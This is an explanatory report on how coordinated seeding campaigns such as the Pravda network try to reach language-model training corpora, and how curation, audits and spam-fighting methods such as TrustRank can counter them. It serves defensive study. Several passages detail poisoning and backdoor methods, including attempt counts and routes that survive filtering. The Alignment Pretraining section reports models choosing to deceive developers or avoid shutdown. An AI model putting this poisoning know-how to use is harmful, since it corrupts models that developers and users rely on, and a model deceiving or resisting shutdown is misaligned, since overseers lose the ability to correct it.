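# Defending AI training corpora against coordinated seeding campaigns

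## What a seeding campaign is and where curation can stop it

Companies train large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, largely on text from the public web. Anyone can publish there, so anyone can try to get text into a future model's training data. A seeding campaign is the coordinated publication of many documents meant to change future models' beliefs or behavior. Some governments, marketing firms and activists now appear to run such campaigns.

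Curation covers the steps between crawling the web and training: text extraction, filtering, deduplication, weighting and mixing. A developer controls each step and can inspect documents at every one. After training, the developer loses most of that control, because the text's influence is spread across the model's billions of numerical weights and can't be removed by deleting a file.

### From web page to model

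Before a model can learn from an article on a propaganda site, a crawler has to find it. Many developers start from Common Crawl, a public archive that releases a new crawl of roughly 2 billion pages each month. A site can help crawlers through its robots.txt file, which lists the parts they may visit and often points to a sitemap, a directory of the site's pages. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), attributes one Russian network's presence in Common Crawl partly to how its sites set up these two files. At this stage a developer can record the host (one website as a crawler sees it, such as en.wikipedia.org), the date and the number of pages per host, and can look up the domain's registration date and server. These details begin the document's provenance, which is the record of its host, operator, date and original source.

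Extraction software then removes menus, advertisements and code and keeps the article. Common Crawl's bot saves raw HTML and does not run JavaScript, so if a page loads its text by script, there is no article to extract. DFRLab found this with Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public relations firms that redistribute state media. The archived pages it spot-checked held no article text, while paid press releases on the same sites, written in plain HTML, were captured. A developer can check at this stage how much text each host yields. The raw HTML also contains page templates, icons and outgoing links, which are good evidence that two sites share an operator. Extraction discards these, so a developer who may want that evidence later has to save it before extraction.

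Language and quality filters come next. A language identifier sorts the documents, simple rules remove pages that are too short or too repetitive, and many developers add a classifier that scores how closely a page resembles text they consider good. These filters measure form, so a fluent false article passes about as easily as a fluent true one. The useful check at this stage is to count how many pages pass from each host and in each language, and to look more closely at any sudden rise.

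Deduplication removes exact copies, which are easy to find, and near-duplicates, which share most of their wording with another document. Software finds near-duplicates by comparing overlapping runs of words. A campaign that pastes one text onto fifty hosts is therefore reduced to roughly one document, but translations and rewrites share too little wording with the original to be caught. The same text appearing on fifty hosts within an hour also points to coordination, and a pipeline that deletes the copies without logging them destroys that evidence. Meta applies its own deduplication, filtering and quality scoring to its data, but outsiders mostly do not know how thoroughly any given company does this.

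Finally, the developer decides how often to sample each source in training. Reference works might appear several times and ordinary web pages once. Downweighting a document means sampling it less often without removing it. The developer needs to check what share of each topic comes from one operator, because a few hundred pages can be a negligible part of the corpus and still be most of what it contains on an obscure subject.

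After training, only the model itself is left to test. DFRLab gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, an open model from Meta, the opening sentence of a 2023 article by the Russian state outlet RT, and the model completed the article almost word for word. This shows that the text was in the training data, but a failure to complete it would have proved little, because models learn from a great deal of text that they cannot reproduce.

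A document's inclusion probability is the chance that it ends up in the final training corpus when someone tries to place it on the web. It is the product of the pass rates at each stage along the way. As a hypothetical example, if crawlers pick up half of a campaign's pages, extraction yields text from 90 percent of those, filters pass 40 percent of the remainder and deduplication keeps a third, the inclusion probability is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.33, or about 6 percent. This figure is an average, and pages from one host tend to pass or fail together, so a decision about a host or an operator can admit or exclude thousands of documents at once.

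### Seeding, spam and retrieval manipulation

Ordinary web spam needs human readers because the spammer wants a click, a sale or a search ranking that leads to one, and the text is mostly filler. In a seeding campaign, the text itself is the payload, meant for a training corpus, and no human needs to read it. Low traffic therefore doesn't show that a seeding campaign has failed, as it would for spam.

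The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, coined the term "LLM grooming" for this practice in *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025). It distinguishes grooming from search engine optimization by malign intent. That distinction is reasonable but hard for developers to apply, because they cannot see intent in a crawl. They can see signs of coordination, such as a common operator, synchronized publishing, or one story on many hosts. Newspaper chains and wire services show the same signs, so somebody still has to judge the purpose of the coordination.

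Retrieval manipulation is a separate problem from seeding training data. Many chatbots search the web when a user asks a question and build the answer from the pages they find, so a bad page can spoil the answer even if no model ever trained on it. The chatbot's operator can block the offending domain and end the effect the same day, but there is no comparably quick fix for text that has already gone into training. The same page can do harm by either route, and it is often impossible to tell which from the chatbot's answer alone.

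### The Pravda network

The best-documented suspected case is the Pravda network, a large group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages. VIGINUM, the French government service that monitors foreign digital interference, first described it publicly in its 2024 report *Portal Kombat*.

VIGINUM began with a single site aimed at France. It found four sister sites, for German, Polish, Spanish and English readers, that shared the first site's IP address on a Russian server, HTML structure, design and external links. Four of the five had the same registration date in June 2023. A string in the source code then led to 41 sites aimed at Russian speakers in Ukraine, which had the same favicon (the small icon in a browser tab) and neighboring IP addresses. From the IP addresses, VIGINUM found 147 older sites, some dating from 2013, for a total of 193. In the second part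 of the report, VIGINUM traced the network to TigerWeb, a web development company in Crimea whose name and logo appeared in the footers of archived pages. Registration records also showed bursts of activity, such as 30 portals registered within a few minutes on one day in November 2018.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from servers, registration records and page code. The article text would have revealed little beyond copying, because the sites only republish posts from Telegram channels, Russian news agencies and local institutions, often in machine translation. Blocking Pravda hosts therefore has a limited effect, since the same claims remain available at the original sources.

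The Pravda network publishes a large volume of articles, but some of the figures in circulation are unreliable. VIGINUM counted 152,464 articles from just five sites in under three months of 2023. By February 2025 the American Sunlight Project knew of 97 sites on 182 domains and subdomains, and it estimated that they published more than 3.6 million articles a year, extrapolating from ten randomly chosen sites over 48 hours. One of the ten supplied more than half of the articles in the sample, and the site aimed at the United States, which the sample missed, published more in 48 hours than all ten together. Others have since wrongly repeated the estimate as a count for 2024. Running totals are more reliable. Myth Detector's *Pravda Network*, a page from a fact-checking site, gives 5,089,708 articles as of 8 August 2025. DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network*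 (2026) shows that the network was still active in February 2026, when more than twenty of its sites carried the same unfounded story about a phone call between the Ukrainian president and the Belgian prime minister.

Few people read this material. The five sites that VIGINUM studied most closely averaged about 31,000 visits each in November 2023, and a later site devoted to NATO drew about 1,000 visitors a month. The American Sunlight Project also noted that the sites had no search function, poor formatting and unreliable scrolling, and concluded that their most likely audience was automated. It suggested that the operators might also want to saturate the web so that other sites pick the material up, and to make claims feel true by repeating them from many apparent sources.

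The evidence that the network was meant to influence AI is circumstantial. John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist based in Moscow, told a roundtable there in January 2025 that spreading Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI", which shows that people in those circles had the idea. But TigerWeb's founder was already registering news portals in bulk in 2013, long before chatbots, so the network may be an old method used at greater scale. The motive makes little difference to curation, because the pages are in Common Crawl either way. DFRLab counted about 40,000 of the network's English-language pages there by November 2025.

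### Two audits of what chatbots repeat

The most widely quoted evidence that the network affects AI systems comes from NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025). NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, chose 15 false claims that Pravda sites had spread and tested ten chatbots on each in three ways: with a neutral question, a question that assumed the claim was true, and a request designed to produce misinformation. The chatbots repeated the claim in about a third of their answers, debunked it in 48 percent and gave no useful answer in 18 percent.

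A month later, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) at the universities of Manchester and Bern ran a smaller test with a very different result. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, they asked four chatbots 13 yes-or-no questions. Five came from NewsGuard's audit, three concerned well-known claims that the press had widely debunked, and five concerned details so narrow that only Pravda pages covered them.

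| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Published March 2025 | Run on 22 April 2025 |
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Prompts | 15 claims in 3 styles | 13 questions, each put 8 times to each chatbot |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Answers that backed the false claim | 33.55% | 5% (21 answers) |
| Answers with a link to Pravda | 12% (56 answers) | 8% (34 answers) |

Much of the gap probably comes from differences in how the two audits were designed. Two thirds of NewsGuard's prompts either presupposed the falsehood or tried to elicit it. NewsGuard also counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated the claim with only a caveat urging caution, whereas the academic team checked whether the chatbot had confirmed the claim. All four chatbots in the later audit were among NewsGuard's ten, but NewsGuard did not publish results for individual chatbots, so nobody can compare the two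 audits on the same chatbots. Alyukov and colleagues add that NewsGuard released neither its full set of prompts nor its coding scheme. The two audits differ much less in the share of answers that linked to Pravda than in their headline figures.

The academic team attributed its results to data voids, which are topics with so little genuine text that a few documents dominate them. The team reasoned that if grooming had worked, Pravda links should have appeared across all kinds of question. The general questions produced no Pravda links, NewsGuard's prompts produced 14, and the narrow questions produced 20.

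That is decent evidence against broad contamination, at least for the chatbots of early 2025 and for prompts in English. It is weaker evidence against seeding, because a campaign can work by filling data voids. Alyukov and colleagues doubt that Pravda targets voids, since it copies pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media cover the subject. But a network that copies this indiscriminately will fill voids even without targeting them.

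Neither audit measured training data. The chatbots could search the web, and a link to a page suggests that the chatbot retrieved it. In the later audit, Microsoft's Copilot produced 28 of the 34 links to Pravda. Google's Gemini produced none, yet it gave 14 of the 21 answers that backed a false claim. Gemini's errors could have come from its training, from other pages it found or from invention, and auditing its answers cannot show which. A developer has to search the corpus to find out whether seeded text reached a model.

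### How much text it takes

An experiment by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute shows that at least one kind of seeding attack can work even in a corpus of hundreds of billions of tokens (the words and word fragments that models process). In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The training data included 100, 250 or 500 documents in which a rare trigger phrase preceded random gibberish. The researchers wanted to plant a backdoor that would make a model write normally until the phrase appeared and then produce nonsense.

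The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training tokens. Success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the corpus. A second set of runs, in which the trigger made a model switch from English to German, followed the same pattern. Further training on clean text slowly weakened that backdoor, so DFRLab slightly overstates the case when it calls a full retrain the only fix for harmful content once a model has learned it.

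A backdoor of this kind differs from a changed belief because its trigger phrase means nothing elsewhere in the corpus, so no other text competes with the poisoned documents. A false claim about the war in Ukraine competes with all the other text about the war, so the proportion of true to false text may well matter. In a data void there is little competing text, and the backdoor result is perhaps a better guide. In its summary of the work, Anthropic leaves open whether the pattern holds for larger models or more complex behaviors.

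Anthropic also observes that an attacker's main obstacle is getting documents into the training set, more than the number required. This is the best argument for curation. If an attack needs 250 documents in the corpus and each published document has a 1 percent chance of inclusion, the attacker has to publish 25,000. The Pravda network publishes that many articles in about two and a half days, at the rate the American Sunlight Project estimated. Filters that reject pages one at a time therefore do little against an operator who publishes by machine. Removing or capping everything from one operator is more promising, because the operator then gains nothing by publishing more pages.

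*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to showing a change in disposition, because it tests what models learn from text about AI itself. The team trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each and varied only the material about AI systems. One model was trained on ordinary web text. The team filtered another model's data with a crude blocklist to remove most discussion of AI, which took out 9.3 percent of the main training data. Two more models were trained on ordinary text plus about 1 percent of synthetic documents, in which AI systems behaved badly for one model and well for the other. The team then gave each model scenarios with two possible actions and counted how often it picked the misaligned one, such as deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown.

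| Training text | Questions the synthetic documents covered | Questions they did not cover |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| About 1% added on badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| About 1% added on well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The added documents on bad behavior had surprisingly little effect. The team wrote about 2,800 of them for each question, and misaligned choices rose by six percentage points on those questions and not at all on the others. Perhaps ordinary web text had already taught the model most of that behavior, since removing that text made a larger difference. The documents on good behavior had a large effect that extended to questions they did not cover. Both doses, at 5.5 billion tokens, were also far larger than any known campaign has achieved. The 40,000 Pravda pages in Common Crawl would total about 30 million tokens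 if they were as long as the synthetic documents.

Timing also mattered. When Tice and colleagues saved the synthetic documents for the last stretch of training, a tenth as much of this text moved the untuned model at least as far. Developers usually reserve that stretch for a smaller, higher-quality mix, so a seeded document that gets into it probably has more effect than one in the general crawl.

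Post-training, which companies use after pretraining to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant, can remove much of this effect. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, the benefit of the good examples lasted through post-training. When both models were instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples made misaligned choices 9 percent of the time, against 34 percent for the model trained on ordinary text. The model trained on documents about badly behaved AI throughout pretraining did slightly better than the ordinary one, though some versions given those documents late still did worse.

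In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested the same documents on a stronger system, a model the size of o4-mini, one of the company's 2025 reasoning models. The team trained one copy on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AI, another on as many about badly behaved AI, and a third on neither. They then trained all three in mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training. On multiple-choice questions like those of Tice and colleagues, the three copies still ranked in the expected order, but with smaller gaps. In more realistic conversations, the copies trained on good and bad documents had similar results on most tests, and both did as well as or better than the third copy. On tasks where the model acted as an agent, the average scores did not differ significantly. The team calls the results preliminary and notes that 340 million tokens may have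 been too few, or that the documents might have worked better earlier in training.

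## Measuring how much seeded text reaches a training corpus

Before paying for a defense, a developer should have a rough idea of how much seeded text the existing pipeline already lets through. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, offer a way to estimate this for text that outsiders add to other people's websites. Their method, HalfLife, splits the inclusion probability into three factors:

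inclusion probability = P(page accepts outside text) × P(text is captured) × P(text survives filtering)

Each factor covers only the pages that got through the stage before.

### Reader comments

The team applied the method to comment sections. For the first factor, they searched 181,857 pages from Common Crawl's December 2025 release for the code of known comment systems and found it on 3.4 percent. For the second, they replaced the comments on saved copies of pages, not live websites, with their own questions and answers, averaging 37.5 words. They then ran the extraction software behind Dolma 3, an open training corpus. The software kept the inserted text on 71.9 percent of the pages.

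For the third factor, they ran Dolma 3's filters on the remaining pages: heuristic filters (simple rules such as length limits and blocked addresses), an English-only language filter, and a quality classifier whose threshold depends on the page's topic. Together, these filters passed 5.5 percent of the pages. A deduplication step made no difference.

| Stage | Share that passes | Left from a million attempts |
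|---|---|---|
| Page has a comment section | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| Extraction keeps the comment | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| Heuristic filters | 28.8% | 7,000 |
| Language filter | 40.4% | 2,800 |
| Quality filter | 47.1% | 1,300 |

The inclusion probability is therefore 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13 percent. (The paper's introduction gives 0.15 percent, but the factors multiply to 0.13.)

Most of the losses don't depend on the comment's content. The filters score whole pages, and a forty-word comment barely changes a page's score. Pages with their original comments passed the filters 7.2 percent of the time, which the team does not consider significantly different from the 5.5 percent for pages with seeded comments. The team also had a language model revise comments over several rounds to get more of them through, but survival did not rise significantly. The filters remove seeded comments at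 about the same rate as the pages around them. Comment-aware extraction, which handles user comments separately from the main text, would lower the second factor instead.

The 0.13 percent figure is for one pipeline, and another developer's figure is likely to differ. Dolma 3's language filter discards about 60 percent of the pages that reach it. A multilingual developer would keep many of those pages, so its figure could be more than twice as high. The figure could also be lower, because not every page with a comment section accepts comments from strangers. In a separate count of 372,883 pages with comment systems, Graf and colleagues found that only 84,429, or 23 percent, took posts without an account. If seeders could use only those pages, the inclusion probability would fall to about 0.03 percent. Spam protection that can't be detected from a saved page would lower it further.

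The formula also leaves out crawling. The team sampled pages that Common Crawl had already collected, so the estimate assumes that the crawler will return after the comment is posted. That is reasonable for an established blog, but for a new site run by a campaign, getting crawled at all may be the hardest step. Planting test documents can measure the whole process, including crawling.

### From a probability to a number of attempts

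If each attempt has probability p of putting a document into the corpus, a seeder who wants n documents there needs n/p attempts on average. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 documents were enough to create a backdoor. At p = 0.0013, getting that many into the corpus would take about 190,000 attempts.

In this calculation, an attempt is a page picked at random from the crawl, and 96.6 percent of those pages have no comment section. An attacker who skips them has to post only about 6,500 comments. The price per surviving document depends on the number of comments posted and the cost of finding pages that have comment sections.

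Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13 percent of Common Crawl is more than Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3, which is 0.067 percent of documents. But seeded comments would reach 0.13 percent of the crawl only if someone attempted every page in it. For a monthly crawl of 2 billion pages, that means posting on 68 million of them to get about 2.7 million into the corpus. A seeder who makes 190,000 attempts gets 250 documents into the corpus, or one for every 8 million pages in that crawl.

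### Advertisements and rewritten text

Graf and colleagues found that advertising fails at the second factor, although it looks like an easier route because anyone can buy space on thousands of sites at once without each owner's approval. They examined more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 archived pages. About 93 percent were empty placeholders, which a script fills only when a browser loads the page, and none contained a text advertisement. The team then reloaded 10,000 pages with a crawler that runs scripts. Most slots filled, but 76 percent of them held a separate embedded document that the surrounding page cannot access. Another 5.6 percent held readable text, but this was either Google's own suggested links or stray code rather than text from advertisers.

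The team left out sponsored articles because the site owner approves them. The result does not extend to sponsored articles or to paid press releases like those on the Glassbridge sites.

After filtering, some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose. Graf and colleagues tested how much planted text survives this step by having GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, paraphrase pages that contained several kinds of it. Claims that one company or product was better than another survived in 65.3 percent of documents, while random characters following a trigger phrase survived in 1.2 percent. When the planted text tied harmful answers to a trigger, the answers survived in 70 percent of documents but the trigger in only 6.7 percent.

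Rewriting is therefore a fairly strong defense against backdoors but a weak one against false claims. Souly and colleagues got their figure of 250 documents from a backdoor that produced gibberish, much like the random characters in this test. If a developer trained only on rewritten text, planting that backdoor would take more than 15 million attempts instead of 190,000. For a claim in ordinary prose, the number of attempts per surviving document would rise by only about half.

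### What the surviving text does to a model

To test whether such comments affect models trained on them, Graf and colleagues trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on Dolma 3 web text mixed with short exchanges that favored Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. The exchanges made up between 0.001 and 0.1 percent of the training tokens. The team gave each model 20 new questions about its pair and compared the probabilities it assigned to two answers that differed only in which company they favored. Models trained on clean text leaned toward the seeded company 52 to 55 percent of the time. The table shows how many percentage points higher this rate was for models trained on the seeded text, before and after instruction tuning, the part of post-training that teaches a model to answer requests.

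| Model size | 0.001% seeded, before tuning | 0.1% seeded, before tuning | 0.001% seeded, after tuning | 0.1% seeded, after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +18.6 | +1.8 | +7.4 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +19.6 | +4.2 | +4.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +19.0 | +2.3 | +2.6 |

Instruction tuning removed most of the effect, and more of it in larger models. At 1.3 billion parameters and the highest dose, the shift fell from 19.0 points to 2.6. The remaining shift may be partly noise, since there were only 60 test questions across the three pairs. Using a hundred times more seeded text hardly changed it. The seeded text in these tests was laid out like chatbot transcripts, which a filter could easily spot. When the team removed the transcript labels and left plain sentences, the largest model still shifted by 18.2 points before tuning, but by −0.3 afterwards.

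The doses were large compared with 250 documents. The 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on about 52 billion tokens, so even 0.001 percent comes to roughly 10,000 comments of the length the team used. At an inclusion probability of 0.13 percent, placing that many would take between 7 and 8 million attempts. The same share of a 15-trillion-token corpus would be about 3 million comments, and placing those would take about as many attempts as there are pages in a whole monthly crawl. As with backdoors, the number of seeded documents may matter, and not only their share of the corpus. In these runs, the effect at the lowest dose grew with model size, and the larger models had also trained on up to twenty times as many seeded comments. But model size and number of comments rose together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

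Instruction tuning sometimes undoes less. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) took Llama 2 13B, a Meta model trained on very little Chinese, and continued its training on news articles scripted by the Chinese government. They then tuned it on English instructions. With only 6,400 articles, almost 80 percent of its answers to Chinese-language questions about China's leaders and institutions were more favorable to the government than the original model's. Other Chinese text had a smaller effect in the same direction. The conditions suited the seeded text unusually well, because it came at the end of pretraining and there were few other Chinese documents to dilute it. They resemble a data void more closely than the car and aircraft comparisons do.

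### Counting known material

HalfLife estimates what a future campaign could achieve. If a campaign's sites are already known, a developer can count their pages, starting by querying Common Crawl's public index to see how many pages from each host are in the archive. DFRLab did this for the English-language Pravda site and found 37 archived articles in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. The site's own list of pages grew much faster, so many of its pages never reached the archive.

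The number of archived pages is only an upper limit on how many enter the training corpus. The empty Glassbridge pages would contribute nothing, and the 40,000 Pravda pages would still have to pass a developer's filters. If they passed Dolma 3's heuristic and quality filters at the same rates as the comment pages, about 5,400 would remain. This figure is a guess, because a machine-translated news site differs from a blog with comments, and deduplication might remove many more pages. A developer can measure the actual number by running its own filters on the archived pages.

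In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) measured how much state media text remained after filtering. They compiled 1,183 web addresses of state media outlets and searched for them in FineWeb, an open corpus of filtered and deduplicated Common Crawl text. State media are not seeding campaigns, and the list includes the BBC as well as RT, but the procedure would work for any list of hosts. These outlets supplied 0.19 percent of English pages in 2025. In the companion corpus for other languages, they supplied 17.8 percent of Uyghur pages and 7.8 percent of Belarusian pages. An average over the whole corpus would hide the differences between languages, so a developer should count by language, and preferably by topic as well.

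Exposure can also change without anyone publishing more, as the English figures show. Among the state media pages, the share from outlets under government control rose from 39 percent in 2013 to 93 percent in 2025. Li and colleagues attribute the rise since mid-2024, when the share was about 60 percent, mainly to independent publishers blocking crawlers. The number of pages from independent outlets fell several-fold, while the number from controlled outlets changed much less.

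Repeated captures of the same page complicate any such count. FineWeb removes duplicates within each crawl but not between crawls, so a page that stays online can enter the corpus many times. One seeded comment that nobody deletes may therefore count as several documents. Li and colleagues found 118 million state media articles, but only 58 million after removing duplicates across the whole collection. The larger number better indicates how often the material would appear in training, while the smaller one better indicates how much of it is distinct.

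Counting by host misses copies on other hosts, which is its biggest weakness. Waight and colleagues looked for the text instead. They started with 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to government scripts, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that distributes officially approved content. They compared the five-word sequences in these articles with those in 189 million Chinese documents from CulturaX, another open corpus built from Common Crawl. About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 percent, shared enough sequences to count as a match. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the matching share ranged from 3 to 24 percent.

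Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from a known government or news domain, so a search by host would have missed nearly all the rest. The Pravda network, which republishes other outlets' text, is likely to pose the same problem. Text matching can also flag a critic who quotes a scripted article at length. It measures how far the wording has spread but doesn't show who spread it or why.

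### Completion probes

People outside a company usually cannot search its training data, and a developer who builds on another company's model may be in the same position. They can only test the model, for example with a completion probe like the one in which DFRLab gave Llama 3.1 405B Base the opening of an RT article. DFRLab tried the same probe on other material, with mixed results:

| Material | In Common Crawl | Result of the probe |
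|---|---|---|
| RT article from January 2023 alleging US biological laboratories in Ukraine | Archived at least 17 times in 2023 | Reproduced almost word for word |
| Reliable Russian News, a site of the Russian operation Doppelgänger | Nearly 10,000 pages | Not reproduced |
| Glassbridge articles | Empty shells | Not reproduced |
| Press release for a Chinese state television documentary | Press releases on Glassbridge sites archived with their text | Reproduced almost word for word |
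| English-language Pravda site | About 40,000 pages, nearly all archived after the model's cutoff | Not testable |

A model's ability to complete a passage does not prove that the passage was in its training data. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters and collected 50-token passages that the models could complete. They deleted every exact copy of those passages from the training data and trained new models from scratch. The new models still completed about 40 percent of the passages. Some of these had near-duplicates in the data, some survived as shorter fragments, and some were predictable, such as lists of numbers. When the team also deleted partial matches, the figure fell to about 1 percent.

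The RT article is long and specific, so Llama almost certainly learned it from its training data, though not necessarily from RT's own page. DFRLab thinks the 17 captures probably explain the result. But according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's description of how it built the model, the company kept only the latest version of the page at each web address and then removed near-duplicates across the whole dataset. If the captures shared one address, at most one of them reached training. Reprints and partial quotations on other sites may have contributed more to what Llama memorized. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, found that an altered copy of a passage can add up to 0.8 times as much to memorization as an exact copy, and that such copies are common in real training data even after deduplication. Press releases also normally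 run on many sites at once, so the model's ability to repeat the press release does not establish that any Glassbridge page got through Meta's filters.

The probe's failure on Reliable Russian News is even harder to interpret. Meta may have filtered the site out, or the model may have learned from its articles without being able to repeat them. The probe can't distinguish between these possibilities. It therefore can't establish that getting into Common Crawl was not enough to get into the model, as DFRLab suggests, though this is true in general.

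The model's cutoff date also limits what the audit can show. Llama 3.1's training data ends in December 2023, and by November 2024 Common Crawl still held only 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site, so probing this model cannot show whether the later 40,000 pages have entered anyone's training data. DFRLab chose Llama 3.1 because companies release few raw models of that size, and chatbots' later training tends to hide what they have memorized. The model was about two generations behind the leading systems when DFRLab published the audit in April 2026. Probing an old model can show which older material got past one company's filters, but it cannot be used to estimate current exposure.

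Probes are more informative when they use many passages and a comparison group. Waight and colleagues selected 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated Chinese media and 1,000 typical of other Chinese web text. They gave commercial models the first half of each phrase and counted the phrase as memorized if the model's continuation closely matched the second half. The models completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of the state media phrases, at least as high a rate as for the other phrases. The state media phrases were also less predictable by a statistical measure, so guessing is an unlikely explanation.

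*Memorization Evidence*, a page on the project's website, reports higher rates for models from 2026, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Part of that increase may come from the method. The newer scoring counts a match if the expected words appear anywhere in the answer, and the team allowed newer models' answers to be up to four times as long as older models' answers, so matches are more likely. Comparing state media phrases with ordinary phrases within one model avoids this problem because both are tested the same way.

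## What search engines learned from fighting web spam

Search engines have dealt with mass-published text for more than 25 years, and they face much the same problem as model developers. Publishing is cheap, and there are far too many pages for people to check each one.

### PageRank and link farms

Authors control the words on their own pages, so a search engine that ranks by words alone is easy to fool. PageRank, the algorithm Google started with, looks at links from other pages instead. Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004), in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, give the score r of a page p as

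r(p) = α × Σ r(q)/ω(q) + (1 − α)/N

The sum covers every page q that links to p, ω(q) is the number of pages that q links to, N is the number of pages on the web, and α is usually 0.85. Each page passes on 85 percent of its score, split equally among the pages it links to. Every page also receives the same small amount, (1 − α)/N, regardless of how many pages link to it.

Link farms exploit that small amount. A spammer who creates a thousand pages collects it a thousand times and can send it all to one target page. In *Link Spam Alliances*, Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina (2005) showed that the best arrangement is for the supporting pages to link only to the target and for the target to link back to them. With k supporting pages and no links from outside the farm, the target's score is (αk + 1)/((1 + α)N). For a thousand supporting pages this is 460/N, about 3,000 times the score of a page that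 nobody links to.

Farms can gain more by cooperating. If two farms of that size link their targets to each other and remove their links back to the supporting pages, both targets rise to 851/N. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina also modeled ten farms with between 1,000 and 10,000 supporting pages. When every target linked to every other, all ten gained, and the smallest farm gained the most. When the targets linked in a ring, the largest farm scored lower than it would have alone.

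Machine-built link farms contain improbably many pages with exactly the same number of links. The targets in an alliance of farms also hold up to 1/(1 − α), or 6.7, times as much PageRank as they receive from pages outside their group. Another method recalculates the scores so that only known good pages receive the starting amount, then looks for pages whose scores fall sharply. On a 2003 index of 31 million sites, this method flagged 25,000, and about 95 percent of them were targets of very large farms.

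That precision is excellent, but it applies only to the largest farms. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina add that irregular farms often escape the first method, and that the second also flags bloggers who frequently link to each other. Operators who make a farm irregular to avoid detection lose some ranking. Seeders don't face this trade-off, because their text can enter a corpus without any links between their sites. Link analysis will therefore miss some campaigns entirely, unless the developer weights hosts by their links, which gives seeders a reason to build farms.

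### TrustRank

Gyöngyi and colleagues started from the observation that good pages seldom link to bad ones. Their algorithm, TrustRank, has people vet a few sites and then spreads trust outward from those sites along links:

1. Rank all pages as possible seeds by running PageRank with every link reversed. This favors pages that lead to many others.
2. Have people inspect the top candidates and keep only the good ones.
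3. Build a list d with one entry per page. The seeds get equal shares that add up to 1, and every other page gets zero.
4. Starting from t = d, compute t = α·T·t + (1 − α)·d repeatedly until the scores settle. T is the table that splits each page's score equally among the pages it links to.

The formula is PageRank, except that only the seeds receive a starting amount of trust. Creating a thousand new pages therefore creates no trust, and a link farm has none to concentrate until a page that already has trust links to it.

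A web of five pages shows what happens then. An encyclopedia is the only seed. It links to a newspaper, which links back. A new blog links to the encyclopedia, but nobody links to the blog. The last two pages are a farm's target and its supporting page, which link to each other. The newspaper then runs a sponsored article with a link to the target. With α at 0.85, the scores are:

| Page | PageRank before the article | TrustRank before | TrustRank after |
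|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia (seed) | 0.29 | 0.54 | 0.23 |
| Newspaper | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| New blog | 0.03 | 0 | 0 |
| Farm target | 0.20 | 0 | 0.31 |
| Farm's supporting page | 0.20 | 0 | 0.26 |

Before the article, the farm holds 40 percent of all PageRank and no trust. Afterwards it holds 57 percent of the trust, and its target outscores the encyclopedia. The newspaper passes the farm 0.085 of trust in each round (half of 85 percent of its 0.20). The farm's pages link only to each other, so they lose just 15 percent of their trust per round, and their trust builds up until that loss equals the 0.085 coming in.

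The tiny web exaggerates the damage, since a real newspaper links to thousands of pages and would pass little trust to any one of them. But the people who vetted the seeds made no mistake. The failure happened at a site they never looked at, and the honest blog scored zero throughout.

Gyöngyi and colleagues tested the method on the search engine AltaVista's August 2003 index, after grouping its pages into 31 million sites. They took the 25,000 best seed candidates and removed every site that no major web directory listed, because many of the top candidates were spam sites that had copied a whole directory. This left about 7,900 sites. Gyöngyi inspected the first 1,250 by hand and kept 178, all controlled by an identifiable institution such as a university, government body or company.

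For the evaluation, the team sorted all sites by PageRank into 20 bands with equal total scores and sampled 50 sites from each. This heavily overrepresented popular sites, since the top band contained 86 sites and the bottom one 5 million. Gyöngyi could classify 748 of the 1,000 sampled sites, 613 as good and 135 as spam. The top five bands by TrustRank contained almost no spam. In the second band by PageRank, almost 20 percent of the sites were spam, and TrustRank moved these down by seven bands on average.

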